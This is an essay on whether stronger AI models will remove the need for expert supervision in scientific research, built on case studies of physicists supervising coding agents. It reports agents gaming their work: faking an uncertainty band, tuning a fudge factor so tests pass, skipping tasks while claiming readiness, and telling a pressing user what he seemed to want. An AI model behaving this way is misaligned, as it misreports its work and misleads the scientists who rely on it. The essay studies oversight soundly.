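# Will stronger AI models remove the need for expert supervision in scientific work?

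## What exactly is being claimed?

Scientists have begun to give research tasks to large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce new text, code and mathematics on request. Hogg (2026) writes in *Why do we do astrophysics?* that such models can already design an astrophysics project, carry it out, write it up and referee it. They also make mistakes. The obvious safeguard is expert supervision, in which a person who knows the field directs the model's work and checks it before anyone relies on it. Scientists disagree about whether they will still need this supervision as the models improve.

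Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this question in his essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (30 March 2026). He argued that stronger models will widen the range of problems a supervised system can tackle, but that someone who understands the physics will still have to supervise it. His position combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

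### Agents, supervisors and checks

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, as Willison (2025) defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is anything the model can operate through software, such as a literature search, a code interpreter, a star catalogue or even a telescope. Ciuca (2026), in slides for a talk to astronomers, breaks the loop into planning, acting, observing the result and revising the plan.

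The loop matters for supervision. Someone who asks a chatbot single questions reads each answer before asking the next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research agents from ordinary prompting by whether the system picks the next action. When it does, a person may see nothing between the instruction and the finished result.

Suppose an astronomer wants an agent to estimate the age of the universe from a new catalogue of galaxies. She has to pick the question, judging that it is worth asking and that these data can answer it. She has to specify the task by saying which galaxies to leave out, what to assume about dark energy, and how precise the answer must be. She has to demand checks, such as running the same program on a simulated universe whose age she already knows. If the agent returns a figure of nine billion years, she has to recognise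 it as wrong, which she can do without knowing the right figure because she knows of stars older than that. When the paper comes out under her name, she is responsible for it. For Hogg, an author has to be the kind of entity that can take responsibility, which today's language models are not.

A check is any procedure that separates correct output from incorrect output, such as an experiment, a colleague's careful reading, a program that verifies a proof line by line, or another model's opinion. A check's detection rate is the share of wrong results it catches, and this rate varies widely. Judging work by its polish catches very few errors. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), generation produces plausible results, but a check has to establish that they are reliable, and nobody can do that from the surface of a paper. Somebody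 has to reconstruct the argument, and every later reader who wants to be sure has to do the same. Ding and colleagues treat finishing a research task and verifying its claims as separate achievements.

### Karamanis's argument, step by step

Karamanis starts from *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), published a week earlier, in which Schwartz described supervising Claude, a model made by Anthropic, through a theoretical physics calculation that became a publishable paper. The argument is roughly as follows.

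1. Models can already produce publishable results when a competent person supervises them.
2. So the ability of the models is no longer the bottleneck. The supervision is.
3. Stronger models will broaden the range of problems that a supervised agent can tackle, without eliminating the need for a human who understands the subject.
4. That human must still know what the answer should look like and which checks to demand, and must sense that something is off before being able to say why.
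5. This instinct comes from years of failing at routine work, and nobody can buy it with a subscription.
6. Making the models smarter leaves the problem in place and makes it harder to see.

Step 3 is a forecast, and it does not follow from steps 1 and 2, which describe the present. If supervision is the bottleneck this year, better supervision would help this year, but next year's model may or may not still lack what the supervisor supplies.

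Step 5 comes closest to filling this gap, but it concerns how people acquire the instinct. Karamanis's conclusion also requires that models have no other way to acquire the same judgement, and he gives no argument for that. In fairness, most of the essay is about training young scientists, which he illustrates with two invented PhD students, and the case about supervision takes up only a couple of paragraphs. He isn't opposed to the tools either, and says he uses agents regularly.

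The essay's wording allows two readings of step 6. One is that the errors themselves become harder to spot, because a better model's wrong answer looks more like a right one. The other is that people stop noticing how much they depend on a supervisor's knowledge, because the output so rarely disappoints them. This unnoticed dependence could also cause people to miss errors. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2023), observed that a person who oversees a machine that is nearly always right loses the ability to catch its mistakes and ends up just pressing the green button.

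Three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), independently reached a similar position in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. What agents can do therefore increasingly exceeds what people can afford to check. Karamanis thinks the knowledge itself is scarce, whereas Catalini and colleagues think the shortage is largely one of hours of attention. Their conclusion also depends heavily on verification remaining a human job. They defend that assumption by warning that AI models with shared blind spots will miss the same errors, creating false confidence when one checks another. Whether they are right depends on how AI models fail, which an economic model can't settle.

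### "Just wait"

Karamanis reports constantly hearing one rebuttal since 2023, which is to just wait, because in a few months or a year the models will no longer hallucinate (state invented things as fact) or fake their plots. He remarks that the goalposts have moved about as fast as the models have improved, but his main answer is that supervision, not the model, limits the work. He seems to be right about this version of "just wait", because an agent that never fabricates anything can still use an approximation where it does not apply, and somebody has to notice the mistake.

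A better version of the reply concerns the supervisor's own skills. Knowing which cross-checks to run in quantum field theory, and roughly what the answer should look like, is part of knowing quantum field theory. If models keep improving at the subject, they should improve at these things too, while human ability stays about the same. Karamanis gives no reason to think that models can't learn what a supervisor knows through training. They may be able to learn instinct too. Even Catalini and colleagues, who want to keep people in charge of verification, raise the possibility that much of human intuition is the brain's processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress.

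The most forceful advocate of this view is Schwartz, the supervisor whose experience Karamanis relies on. Schwartz put the models at the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025 and a second-year in December 2025, and he expected them to reach PhD or postdoc level around March 2027 by what he called "blunt extrapolation". *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he showed a slide at a physics conference in Denver that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not". Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, objected that asking good questions is so far entirely a human skill, though he and Schwartz independently predicted that AI may learn to do it within the next decade. Two ratings by one professor, four months apart, are weak evidence of a trend. But the strong form of the reply doesn't depend on his dates, only on progress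 continuing and including the skills of checking.

*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay about software, considers what is left for a human reviewer if machines both write and review code. Any code that reaches the human has already passed the most critical review that the most capable machine could give. The remaining reason for a human is accountability. If a machine cannot answer for the code, a person has to, and that person needs to understand it. This is a serious reason, but it doesn't depend on the supervisor being better at finding mistakes, and it would apply just as well to a model that made none. Karamanis's argument about stronger models is about mistakes, so accountability has no bearing on it.

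### Four claims in one

Taken apart, his position contains four claims:

- The range claim: as models improve, a supervised agent can handle more kinds of problem, and harder ones.
- The checking claim: the output still contains enough errors that somebody or something has to check it.
- The expertise claim: the checker has to be a person who knows the field.
- The detection claim: the errors that remain get harder to spot.

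The range claim is the least contested, since people who say "just wait" believe it too. It would be doubtful if models kept scoring higher on tests but supervised agents could still finish only the same research problems. Even if the claim is true, it does little to support Karamanis's position unless unsupervised agents do worse on the newly solvable problems. If they do just as well, supervision is not the reason the range widened.

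The checking claim depends on how often agents make mistakes on problems whose answers nobody knew beforehand, and on how much harm those mistakes do. Evidence that errors were too rare and too minor to justify the time and money spent on checking would count against it. The error rate would have to be low, and lower still where mistakes do more harm. Journals send the work of excellent scientists to referees, so an agent that only matched an excellent scientist would still need checking.

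Most of the disagreement is about the expertise claim. Someone can accept that every result needs a check and still deny that an expert has to do it. The claim would be false if a program, an experiment, a second model or an attentive non-expert caught as large a share of an agent's errors as an expert does on the same work. This comparison has to count the expertise of whoever designed the check. If an astronomer wrote a test, it still relies on her knowledge when it runs without her.

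The detection claim is about a rate, and people easily confuse it with the number of errors. Write *e* for the share of an agent's results that are wrong and *d* for the supervisor's detection rate. If she corrects everything she catches, the share of results that are still wrong afterwards is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a weak model gets 40 results in 100 wrong and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so four survive. A stronger model gets only 10 in 100 wrong, but its errors are subtle and she catches 40% of them, so six survive, more than with the weak model. If the stronger model got only five in 100 wrong and she still caught 40%, three would survive. Her results would then be more reliable than with the weak model, but the detection claim would still be true. Evidence against that claim would have to show that the same people, with the same time and tools, catch a steady or rising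 share of the errors as models get stronger, and not just that the number of errors falls.

### For how long, and for which results?

None of these claims has a time limit, though other authors who argue along similar lines to Karamanis do limit theirs. Duraisamy (2026), in *The final few feet*, read the same post by Schwartz and concluded that the scientific interaction between person and model really matters, but he put "right now at least" in his title. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives human experts a role in easing the validation bottleneck "in the short-term", and suggests that disciplines will speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove it. Karamanis pictures a researcher in 2031 using that year's version of Claude to produce results that merely look like science, so he has at least five years in mind, and his phrasing suggests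 longer.

Anyone can test on current systems whether science needs expert supervisors now. Saying that it will need them for years is a forecast, which requires evidence about trends in both the models and the checks on their work. Few people are confident about it. Sokol (2026), in *The Last Astronomers*, a *Science* feature that discusses Karamanis's essay, found that none of the scientists he interviewed seemed sure how their worries would look in a few months or a year. Experiments can't establish that science will always need expert supervisors, because the next model might be an exception. That claim needs an argument of principle, either that some part of expert judgement lies beyond any model or that people have reasons to want a supervisor even when there are no errors to catch. One field in which agents reliably produce new results, with no expert anywhere in the process, would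 be enough to show that the need is not universal.

"Anywhere in the process" matters here because needing an expert for every result is very different from needing one somewhere in the field. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, tells researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists. For individual results, this is the opposite of Karamanis's view, but someone still has to choose the metric and notice if it stops measuring what it should. Parts of astronomy already work this way. Data from Gaia, a European space telescope, reach most astronomers only after a specialist consortium has processed them, and Hogg describes those astronomers as simply end users. They don't recheck the processing, and don't need to, because people in the consortium know how to do it.

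Karamanis means the more demanding version, in which a supervisor who knows the physics reviews each piece of work. Evidence that agents can produce sound results without such review would refute his version, but it wouldn't settle how many experts a field needs to build the checks and keep them reliable.

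## What have expert supervisors caught that the agents missed?

Two physicists have published detailed records of supervising an agent the way Karamanis has in mind, reviewing its work piece by piece. Matthew Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, supervised the calculation that Karamanis's argument starts from. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised an agent that wrote a scientific program in April 2026. Both caught serious mistakes in work that the agent had presented as finished. Their records also show what they had to know to catch each mistake, which is evidence on whether the checker has to be an expert.

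### A calculation in particle physics

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with one number, the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur. At one value the predicted curve has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations break down and give meaningless results. Schwartz set out to correct the prediction there. He chose the problem partly because he was confident he could do the calculation himself. He compared it to the projects advisers give second-year graduate students, where the adviser knows the answer and can check every step.

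He first asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then tested whether a longer series of prompts would work. His rules allowed him only to type instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, which ran as an agent in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if he had also obtained them with text prompts. Models therefore did all the calculating, and the prompts show fairly exactly what he added.

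Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed a plan, and the merged version divided the project into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through them, keeping a separate notes file for each. A supervisor could notice some of the early mistakes without knowing physics. For example, Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. But by the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. By the time Schwartz read the draft closely, it looked professional and the plots came out as expected.

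Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, without finding the errors that caused the mismatch. The most blatant example was the uncertainty band. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of such a calculation by varying certain arbitrary choices and seeing how much the answer changes. Schwartz had asked for the standard three kinds of variation, but Claude dropped one because it was too large and then smoothed the curve. The result looked excellent, and Schwartz says it looks similar to the genuine plot that eventually went into the paper, so nobody could have exposed the fake by inspecting the finished plot.

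The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything later in the paper depended. The formula splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles that emerge from it and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz didn't spot the problem right away either, and he then needed hours to confirm it. He fixed it with one prompt, which told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new function for them from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what followed. It could evidently do the derivation, but hadn't recognised that the problem called for one.

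Schwartz also had to name the cross-checks that are routine in his field, such as testing whether the answer stays the same when an arbitrary energy scale changes and whether it reduces to simpler results in the right limit. Each check revealed bugs. Once he had named a check, Claude ran it in about five minutes. He thinks a student new to it might have needed two weeks.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed terms. None of them could properly apply the field's standard convention for subtracting infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained until he fixed it.

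The project took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He puts the speed-up over working alone at tenfold, but his figures imply a range of roughly six to eleven, and nobody timed the work without Claude. How the two weeks were divided may be more informative, since Claude had a full draft after three days and getting the results right took about another week. At least in this project, then, supervision limited the pace, as Karamanis says.

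### A cosmology program and the number 0.27

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 12 working days and 57 sessions in which Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, already did this calculation, and the new one had to reproduce its results in a form better suited to modern statistical methods. This let Nguyen give every function an oracle test, which compares its output with reference results already known to be right.

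Nguyen logged 15 issues. The agent resolved ten alone, mostly by finding where it had copied a formula or convention incorrectly. Nguyen helped it resolve two others quickly by noticing that a quantity had the wrong size, an error that tests comparing only the shapes of curves could not detect. The remaining three needed his judgement.

These counts are less reliable than they look. Nguyen's ten include the agent's mistaken introduction of a fudge factor, so the agent made nine real repairs without help. His main text and appendix also disagree about the third issue that needed him. The main text lists finding a correct formula, while the appendix lists changing one of the tests. The development log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the credit is based on his memory. Still, it is plausible that the agent generally did well when a test showed a wrong number and the reference program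 showed how to get the right one.

The agent did badly when the whole design was wrong. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us distorts this measurement. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight than across it. Cosmologists summarise the difference in a few averages over angle, called multipoles. After about 24 sessions, the agent's predictions were accurate to better than 1% when it ignored this distortion, but its six multipoles were off by 8% to 86%. It spent the next 33 sessions trying to fix them, but each change improved one multipole and made another worse.

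The cause was a piece of physics that the design left out. Sound waves in the early universe left faint wiggles in the pattern of galaxies, and large-scale motions of matter have since partly smoothed them away. In a map distorted by galaxies' motions, the strength of the smoothing depends on direction:

Σ²(μ) = (1 + *f*(2 + *f*)μ²) × *A* + *f*²μ²(μ² − 1) × *B*

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, *f* is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and *A* and *B* measure the size of the motions. The formula gives *A* across the line of sight, where μ is 0, and (1 + *f*)² × *A* along it, where μ is 1. If *f* is 0.7, the second value is nearly three times the first. The agent's design averaged over angles in advance, using fixed tables of coefficients, which works only if the smoothing is the same in every direction. Because it isn't, no choice of coefficients could have made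 all six multipoles right.

Nguyen first prompted the agent without supplying any physics. He told it that its design might be the wrong approach and asked it to reconsider whether the design could represent the physics at all. The agent reaffirmed the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. Nguyen then supplied the missing idea, that the smoothing depends on angle, and proposed calculating the full spectrum (the amount of clustering at each scale) at a set of angles and then averaging. The agent built this in one session, and the errors fell to 2% or less. At the start of the project, the agent had mapped the two branches of CLASS-PT, one of which included the angle-dependent smoothing. It had reasonably picked the simpler branch and never reconsidered that choice.

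Of the program's nine output spectra, two still missed by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the discrepancy to the simplest part of the calculation, where the wiggles enter as follows:

*P*(*k*) = *S*(*k*) + e^(−Σ²*k*²) × (1 + Σ²*k*²) × *W*(*k*)

*P* is the spectrum, *k* labels the scale, *S* is the smooth part, *W* is the wiggles and Σ² is the strength of the smoothing. The exponential shrinks the wiggles, and the bracket is a correction that partly restores them. The agent multiplied this correction by a number α, searched between 0 and 1 for the best value, and found that α = 0.27 brought the worst error across all nine spectra below 1%. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change.

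The tests passed because the agent had tuned α to the same data the tests used, which came from one standard set of cosmological parameters at one redshift. Passing them was therefore no evidence that α meant anything. The program has to make predictions for other parameters, because cosmologists run such code on many possible universes to see which best fits a survey. An error of even 1% can bias their conclusions. Nguyen argues that α would have given wrong predictions for any other cosmology. It is a little odd that α got through, since his protocol had called for tests at several cosmologies from the start, but those tests did not catch the problem.

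He caught it by setting α to zero and questioning the agent. Without α, the errors rose above 1% even in the spectra that ignore galaxies' motions, which had been accurate long before. To Nguyen this showed that α was compensating for a defect somewhere else. By itself the result is ambiguous, because switching off a genuine physical term would also spoil the agreement. But when he asked what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied the number from CLASS-PT, the agent confirmed that α matched nothing in the derivation and had not been copied, which removed the ambiguity.

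This part of the calculation still mistakenly smoothed the wiggles equally in every direction, although the rest of the program no longer did. Moving it inside the existing loop over angles took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without any tuned number. α was in the program for only 50 minutes, so the mistake did no damage. But Nguyen is probably right that it would have got through a pipeline in which nobody asked such questions.

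### What the supervisors had to know

| Error | Supervisor | Knowledge behind the catch | Could a generic instruction have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped tasks and results left out of the draft | Schwartz | No physics | Yes. An instruction to go through the notes one by one worked |
| Faked uncertainty band | Schwartz | What he had asked for, and how to check that the code did it | Probably, though nobody tried |
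| Bugs that the standard cross-checks revealed | Schwartz | Which checks the field uses | Only if a specialist had listed the checks |
| Quantities of the wrong size | Nguyen | Units and rough magnitudes | Probably, though nobody tried |
| The fudge factor, α = 0.27 | Nguyen | That a number in a theory needs an origin | Yes. A direct question worked, although a written rule had failed |
| Wrong factorization formula | Schwartz | How jets behave in this particular process | Requests to double-check did not find it |
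| Design with equal smoothing in every direction | Nguyen | That the smoothing depends on angle | No. A prompt to reconsider failed |

Catching many of these problems doesn't require a professor. Noticing that an agent has skipped half its tasks takes patience, and checking an uncertainty band against its instructions mostly takes being able to read code. Someone has to know that the standard cross-checks exist, but a specialist could write them down once for a whole class of calculations.

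Nguyen's experience with α suggests that a generic instruction works when the agent can follow it by looking something up, without having to judge whether a rule applies. His written protocol already banned fudge factors, but it relied on the agent to recognise one. The agent classed α as a free parameter inside an existing formula, which kept to the letter of the rule. The question was about where one specific number came from, which the agent could look up. Nguyen proposes making such a question compulsory whenever an agent introduces a parameter. A program with no knowledge of cosmology could ask it, so an expert probably doesn't need to be present to catch this kind of problem, although it took an expert to think of the question.

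The prompt to reconsider the design was just as direct, but it failed. No file contained information on whether the design could represent the physics. To find out, the agent had to work out which physical effect was missing. Nguyen had that knowledge, and the agent had not used it.

Schwartz often told Claude where to look and left the rest to it. At one point Claude wrote in its draft, without deriving it, that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion to its energy. The setup seemed wrong to Schwartz, so he asked Claude to start that part from scratch. Claude then found that the relation was quadratic, and GPT eventually solved the integral. Neither physicist tried telling the AI to rederive every formula from scratch, which might also have exposed the wrong factorization formula but would have taken more computing time.

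A non-expert might not be able to catch errors reliably by challenging Claude's answers. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude hard on a point, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. Someone who challenged every formula in a paper would get some real corrections and some false ones, and would need another way to tell them apart. Schwartz could press selectively because he had a fair idea of which formulas were wrong.

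Nguyen concludes more broadly that the agent lacked "explanatory agency", the ability to evaluate explanations as well as predictions and to ask unprompted whether its current approach is the right one. He thinks it is not obvious that larger models will have this ability. The redesign is good evidence that his agent lacked it on that occasion, but he acknowledges that he did not test whether pointing the agent to the other branch of CLASS-PT, without explaining the physics, would have been enough.

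The project provides very little evidence about larger models, because Nguyen did not compare models. This also weakens his claim that the supervision protocol, not the model's capability, mainly determined whether the output was trustworthy. He would have had to vary the protocol or the model to separate their effects.

### Supervisors on home ground

Both physicists were unusually well placed to recognise a right answer. Schwartz could have done the calculation himself, and Nguyen had a program that already did it. They could therefore identify errors reliably and document them easily, but supervision was also easier than it would be on a question whose answer nobody knows.

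Neither project compared expert supervision with supervision by an attentive outsider, such as a programmer with no training in cosmology, using the same agent and task. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the errors took expertise to catch. Nguyen also acknowledges selection bias, because he stepped in only when the agent was stuck and so recorded no case in which his intuition was wrong or slower than leaving the agent alone.

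The models are also dated. Claude Opus 4.5 was current in December 2025, and several generations have followed it. There is less evidence about newer models, though some of it supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew, and *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports his verdicts.

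The first alleged error concerned a simulation of how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations only because the comparison mixed different ways of calibrating the data. Torrey thought "match" was a generous word but that the evidence supported it. He added that the audit's correction relied on a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid because individual calibrations have known uncertainties. Raising that objection requires knowledge of the field. Torrey checked only a handful of claims, so his verdicts can't be used to estimate an error rate for the 872, but they show that a recent model made mistakes a specialist saw quickly.

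Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, also used a newer model to work outside his specialty. In October 2026 he posted a 123-page preprint, written with the company's GPT-6 Astra, that extends a method for describing certain particles on a grid of points in spacetime. The blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* found no earlier publication by Craig on this approach. He proposed the strategy, and the proof went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts. Astra also carried out tests that Craig and his colleagues devised, including some in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step of a proof.

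If the result holds up, the person directing an agent may not need to be a specialist in the problem, as long as he can consult specialists and use a formal check where one exists. Craig consulted experts repeatedly, so the case would not show that agents can do without them. The result has also not yet been confirmed. The blog post is sympathetic, but its author had not tried to follow the details of the paper.

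### What experts miss

Schwartz and Nguyen could list only the errors they found, so nobody can calculate from their projects what share of the errors they caught. Schwartz didn't catch every error on a single reading, since he overlooked the central formula at first. Other physicists are now using his paper and comparing its predictions with data, which may expose anything he missed.

In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article, published in *Physics Letters B*, is about whether certain changes to quantum theory are compatible with special relativity. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim objected that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. He later added to his post that, on closer inspection, the article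 had a bigger problem, because it pointed in the wrong direction. If he is right, the error got past an expert author and the journal, and Oppenheim also missed it on his first reading. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, found the central idea neat and would have been impressed by a student who came up with it, though he agreed that there were issues and that the model had blind spots about the literature.

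A much more ambitious claim followed a year later. Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity, partly because the usual methods give infinite answers. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a theory for empty spacetime that gives a finite answer in a case where the usual expansion diverges, and that reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop "several of the calculations and proofs" over many months, using about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. He also thanks 15 physicists, some of them very prominent, for discussions and comments on the draft. The paper therefore had more expert attention before release than most, though these physicists didn't necessarily endorse the result.

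Venkatesa Chandrasekaran works at OpenAI and has a Stanford affiliation. At a company event the month before, he had described how he divides work with AI agents, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). He said the scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, try alternative approaches and review arguments. He also said that human judgement is needed to tell whether a result is legitimate.

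Within a day of the preprint's appearance, Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, wrote that it "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory, while calling its author a serious physicist. He thinks the classical part of the argument looks sound and has three main objections to the rest:

- A theory of gravity must not depend on how one labels the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says the preprint adopts this property as an axiom and never shows that a theory with the property exists.
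- The preprint claims that a bounded region of spacetime has only a finite number of independent quantum states. In his view the proof assumes a finite quantity that already contains the conclusion, and the black hole result depends on it.
- The argument that ordinary gravity emerges at large scales uses an operator governing change over time, which he says the preprint never constructs.

Oppenheim is not a neutral referee, because he works on a rival theory and thinks the whole programme of turning classical gravity into a quantum theory is backwards. Other reactions in the first few days were mixed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, who dismissed the preprint as a publicity stunt, and Kajuri, who pointed out that the work in it would once have taken years. Nobody has yet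 published a full independent check.

Oppenheim's objections concern what the preprint assumes and what it leaves out, not slips in the algebra. Chandrasekaran says the physical assumptions are the scientist's responsibility, so if the objections are correct, the mistake might be his own rather than one the model made and he failed to catch. Outsiders can't tell, because the acknowledgements don't identify which calculations and proofs came from the model. Schwartz's rules, by contrast, make it possible to tell who did what. Without such a record, a failed paper by a physicist and a model is poor evidence about either of them.

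The people checking the preprint relied on models too. The atdotde blog post *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) concludes that important issues remain, after its author skimmed the preprint and discussed his concerns with Claude. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare the preprint with each. They listed 21 and reported that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail, but he says he was confident of the verdict because he already knew the problems on which earlier attempts had stalled. He would like physicists who work on each approach to quantum gravity to publish such lists, so that the community can test the next candidate against them.

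## How far do stronger models get without an expert?

Schwartz and Nguyen stepped in when their agents went wrong, so their projects can't show how far the agents would have got alone. Whether an agent needs such help depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and how long its task is. Simple arithmetic shows how these two factors trade off and makes Karamanis's forecast about stronger models testable.

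### Reliability over a long task

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and nobody notices its errors. The chance that every step is right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. It falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
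| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a task of 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing without an error from 37% to 90%, so the task needs much less supervision. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the better model's chance is 37% again. When errors are rare, this chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, which is the error rate times the number of steps. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take on a task ten times as long at the same risk.

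Suppose a supervisor reviews and repairs the work often enough that each stretch between reviews has a 90% chance of being free of errors. She has to review the 99% model's work every 10 steps and the 99.9% model's every 100. A 100-step project with the weaker model therefore takes ten reviews, and so does a 1,000-step project with the stronger one. The stronger model needs a tenth as many reviews per step, but if projects also become ten times longer, she does just as many reviews per project.

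Karamanis's claim then depends on people lengthening their tasks about as fast as models cut their errors, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. Scientists do tend to get more ambitious when their tools improve, but each project is finite. Schwartz's calculation had 102 tasks. Once a model can reliably complete a calculation of that size, its unreliability on one ten times longer doesn't matter for that paper.

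The formula also unrealistically assumes that all steps are equally hard and that all errors are independent and fatal. In practice, many errors are harmless, and one early misunderstanding can cause errors in all the later steps.

More importantly, it assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If the agent finds and repairs a share *c* of its own errors, its error rate falls from *q* to *q* × (1 − *c*). Without any expert help, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

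However, agents find some kinds of error more easily than others. Nguyen's agent repaired copying mistakes that a test exposed, but defended a design that left out the relevant physics. Suppose an agent makes an error it can detect once in 100 steps and one it can't detect once in 1,000. Repairing every detectable error would raise its chance of finishing a 100-step task with no errors left from 33% to 90%. On a 1,000-step task, its chance would still be only 37%, because the errors it can't detect would remain.

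Some decisions aren't steps in a chain, such as which hypothesis to pursue, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. If an agent gets these right with probability *r* and each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, the project succeeds with probability *r* × *p*ⁿ. As *p* approaches 1, this approaches *r*, so an agent that executed every step perfectly but made sound overall decisions in one project out of five would still fail in the other four. Whether a stronger model can do without an expert therefore depends on whether it improves at both the overall decisions and the individual steps.

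### Tasks that a program can score

A common way to summarise how long a task an agent can handle is its time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. If errors struck at a constant rate, one horizon would determine all the others:

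(horizon at success rate *s*) = (50% horizon) × ln *s* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about 1.5% of it. A model that finished 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. A scientist who wants to use results without checking them needs about 99% reliability, so a headline about week-long tasks could easily mislead her. Real agents may not follow these ratios, because they correct some errors and fail some short tasks outright, so measuring reliability at high success rates is better than calculating it.

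Measuring how far agents get without an expert requires tasks that somebody can mark. Agents do very well when a program can do the marking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite evaluations in which agents beat expert humans at speeding up the training of a small language model, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. In each case experts had supplied the score, and the agent could try a change, read its score and keep whatever worked. It didn't need to judge well which changes were promising, because it could quickly find the bad ones from their scores.

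AI companies also report how much of their own research their models do. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, doesn't mention this contribution. The claim may well be true, but time saved is a poor guide to whether the model still needed supervision, since Schwartz also saved months while supervising Claude throughout.

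*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on part of the same work under controlled conditions. Each agent had to choose training data that would improve a small language model at mathematics, coding, finance, medicine and science. It searched a public library of datasets, trained the model on its selection, checked the model's results on practice questions, and repeated this for five rounds without human help. The researchers then tested the model on questions the agent had never seen, so that the agent couldn't succeed by fitting the practice set.

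The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, gained an average of 2.3 percentage points across three small models. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and the third system lost 0.3. These figures come from the round with the best practice score. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and small model, the agent continued past that round and made the model worse on the practice questions. On the unseen questions, averaging the reported changes for Claude Code gives a gain of only about one point by the final round. One of the small models it worked on finished nearly seven points below its starting score in mathematics.

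The agent behaved roughly as if errors were piling up unnoticed, as in the formula, but its errors weren't hidden. It received detailed practice results after every round, and a person with no knowledge of machine learning could have recovered the better model by keeping the one with the highest practice score. Wang and colleagues also found that changing only the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, moved the average gain between 0.2 and 4.3 points. A disappointing result may therefore reflect the agent's software more than the model's limits.

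### Questions without a score

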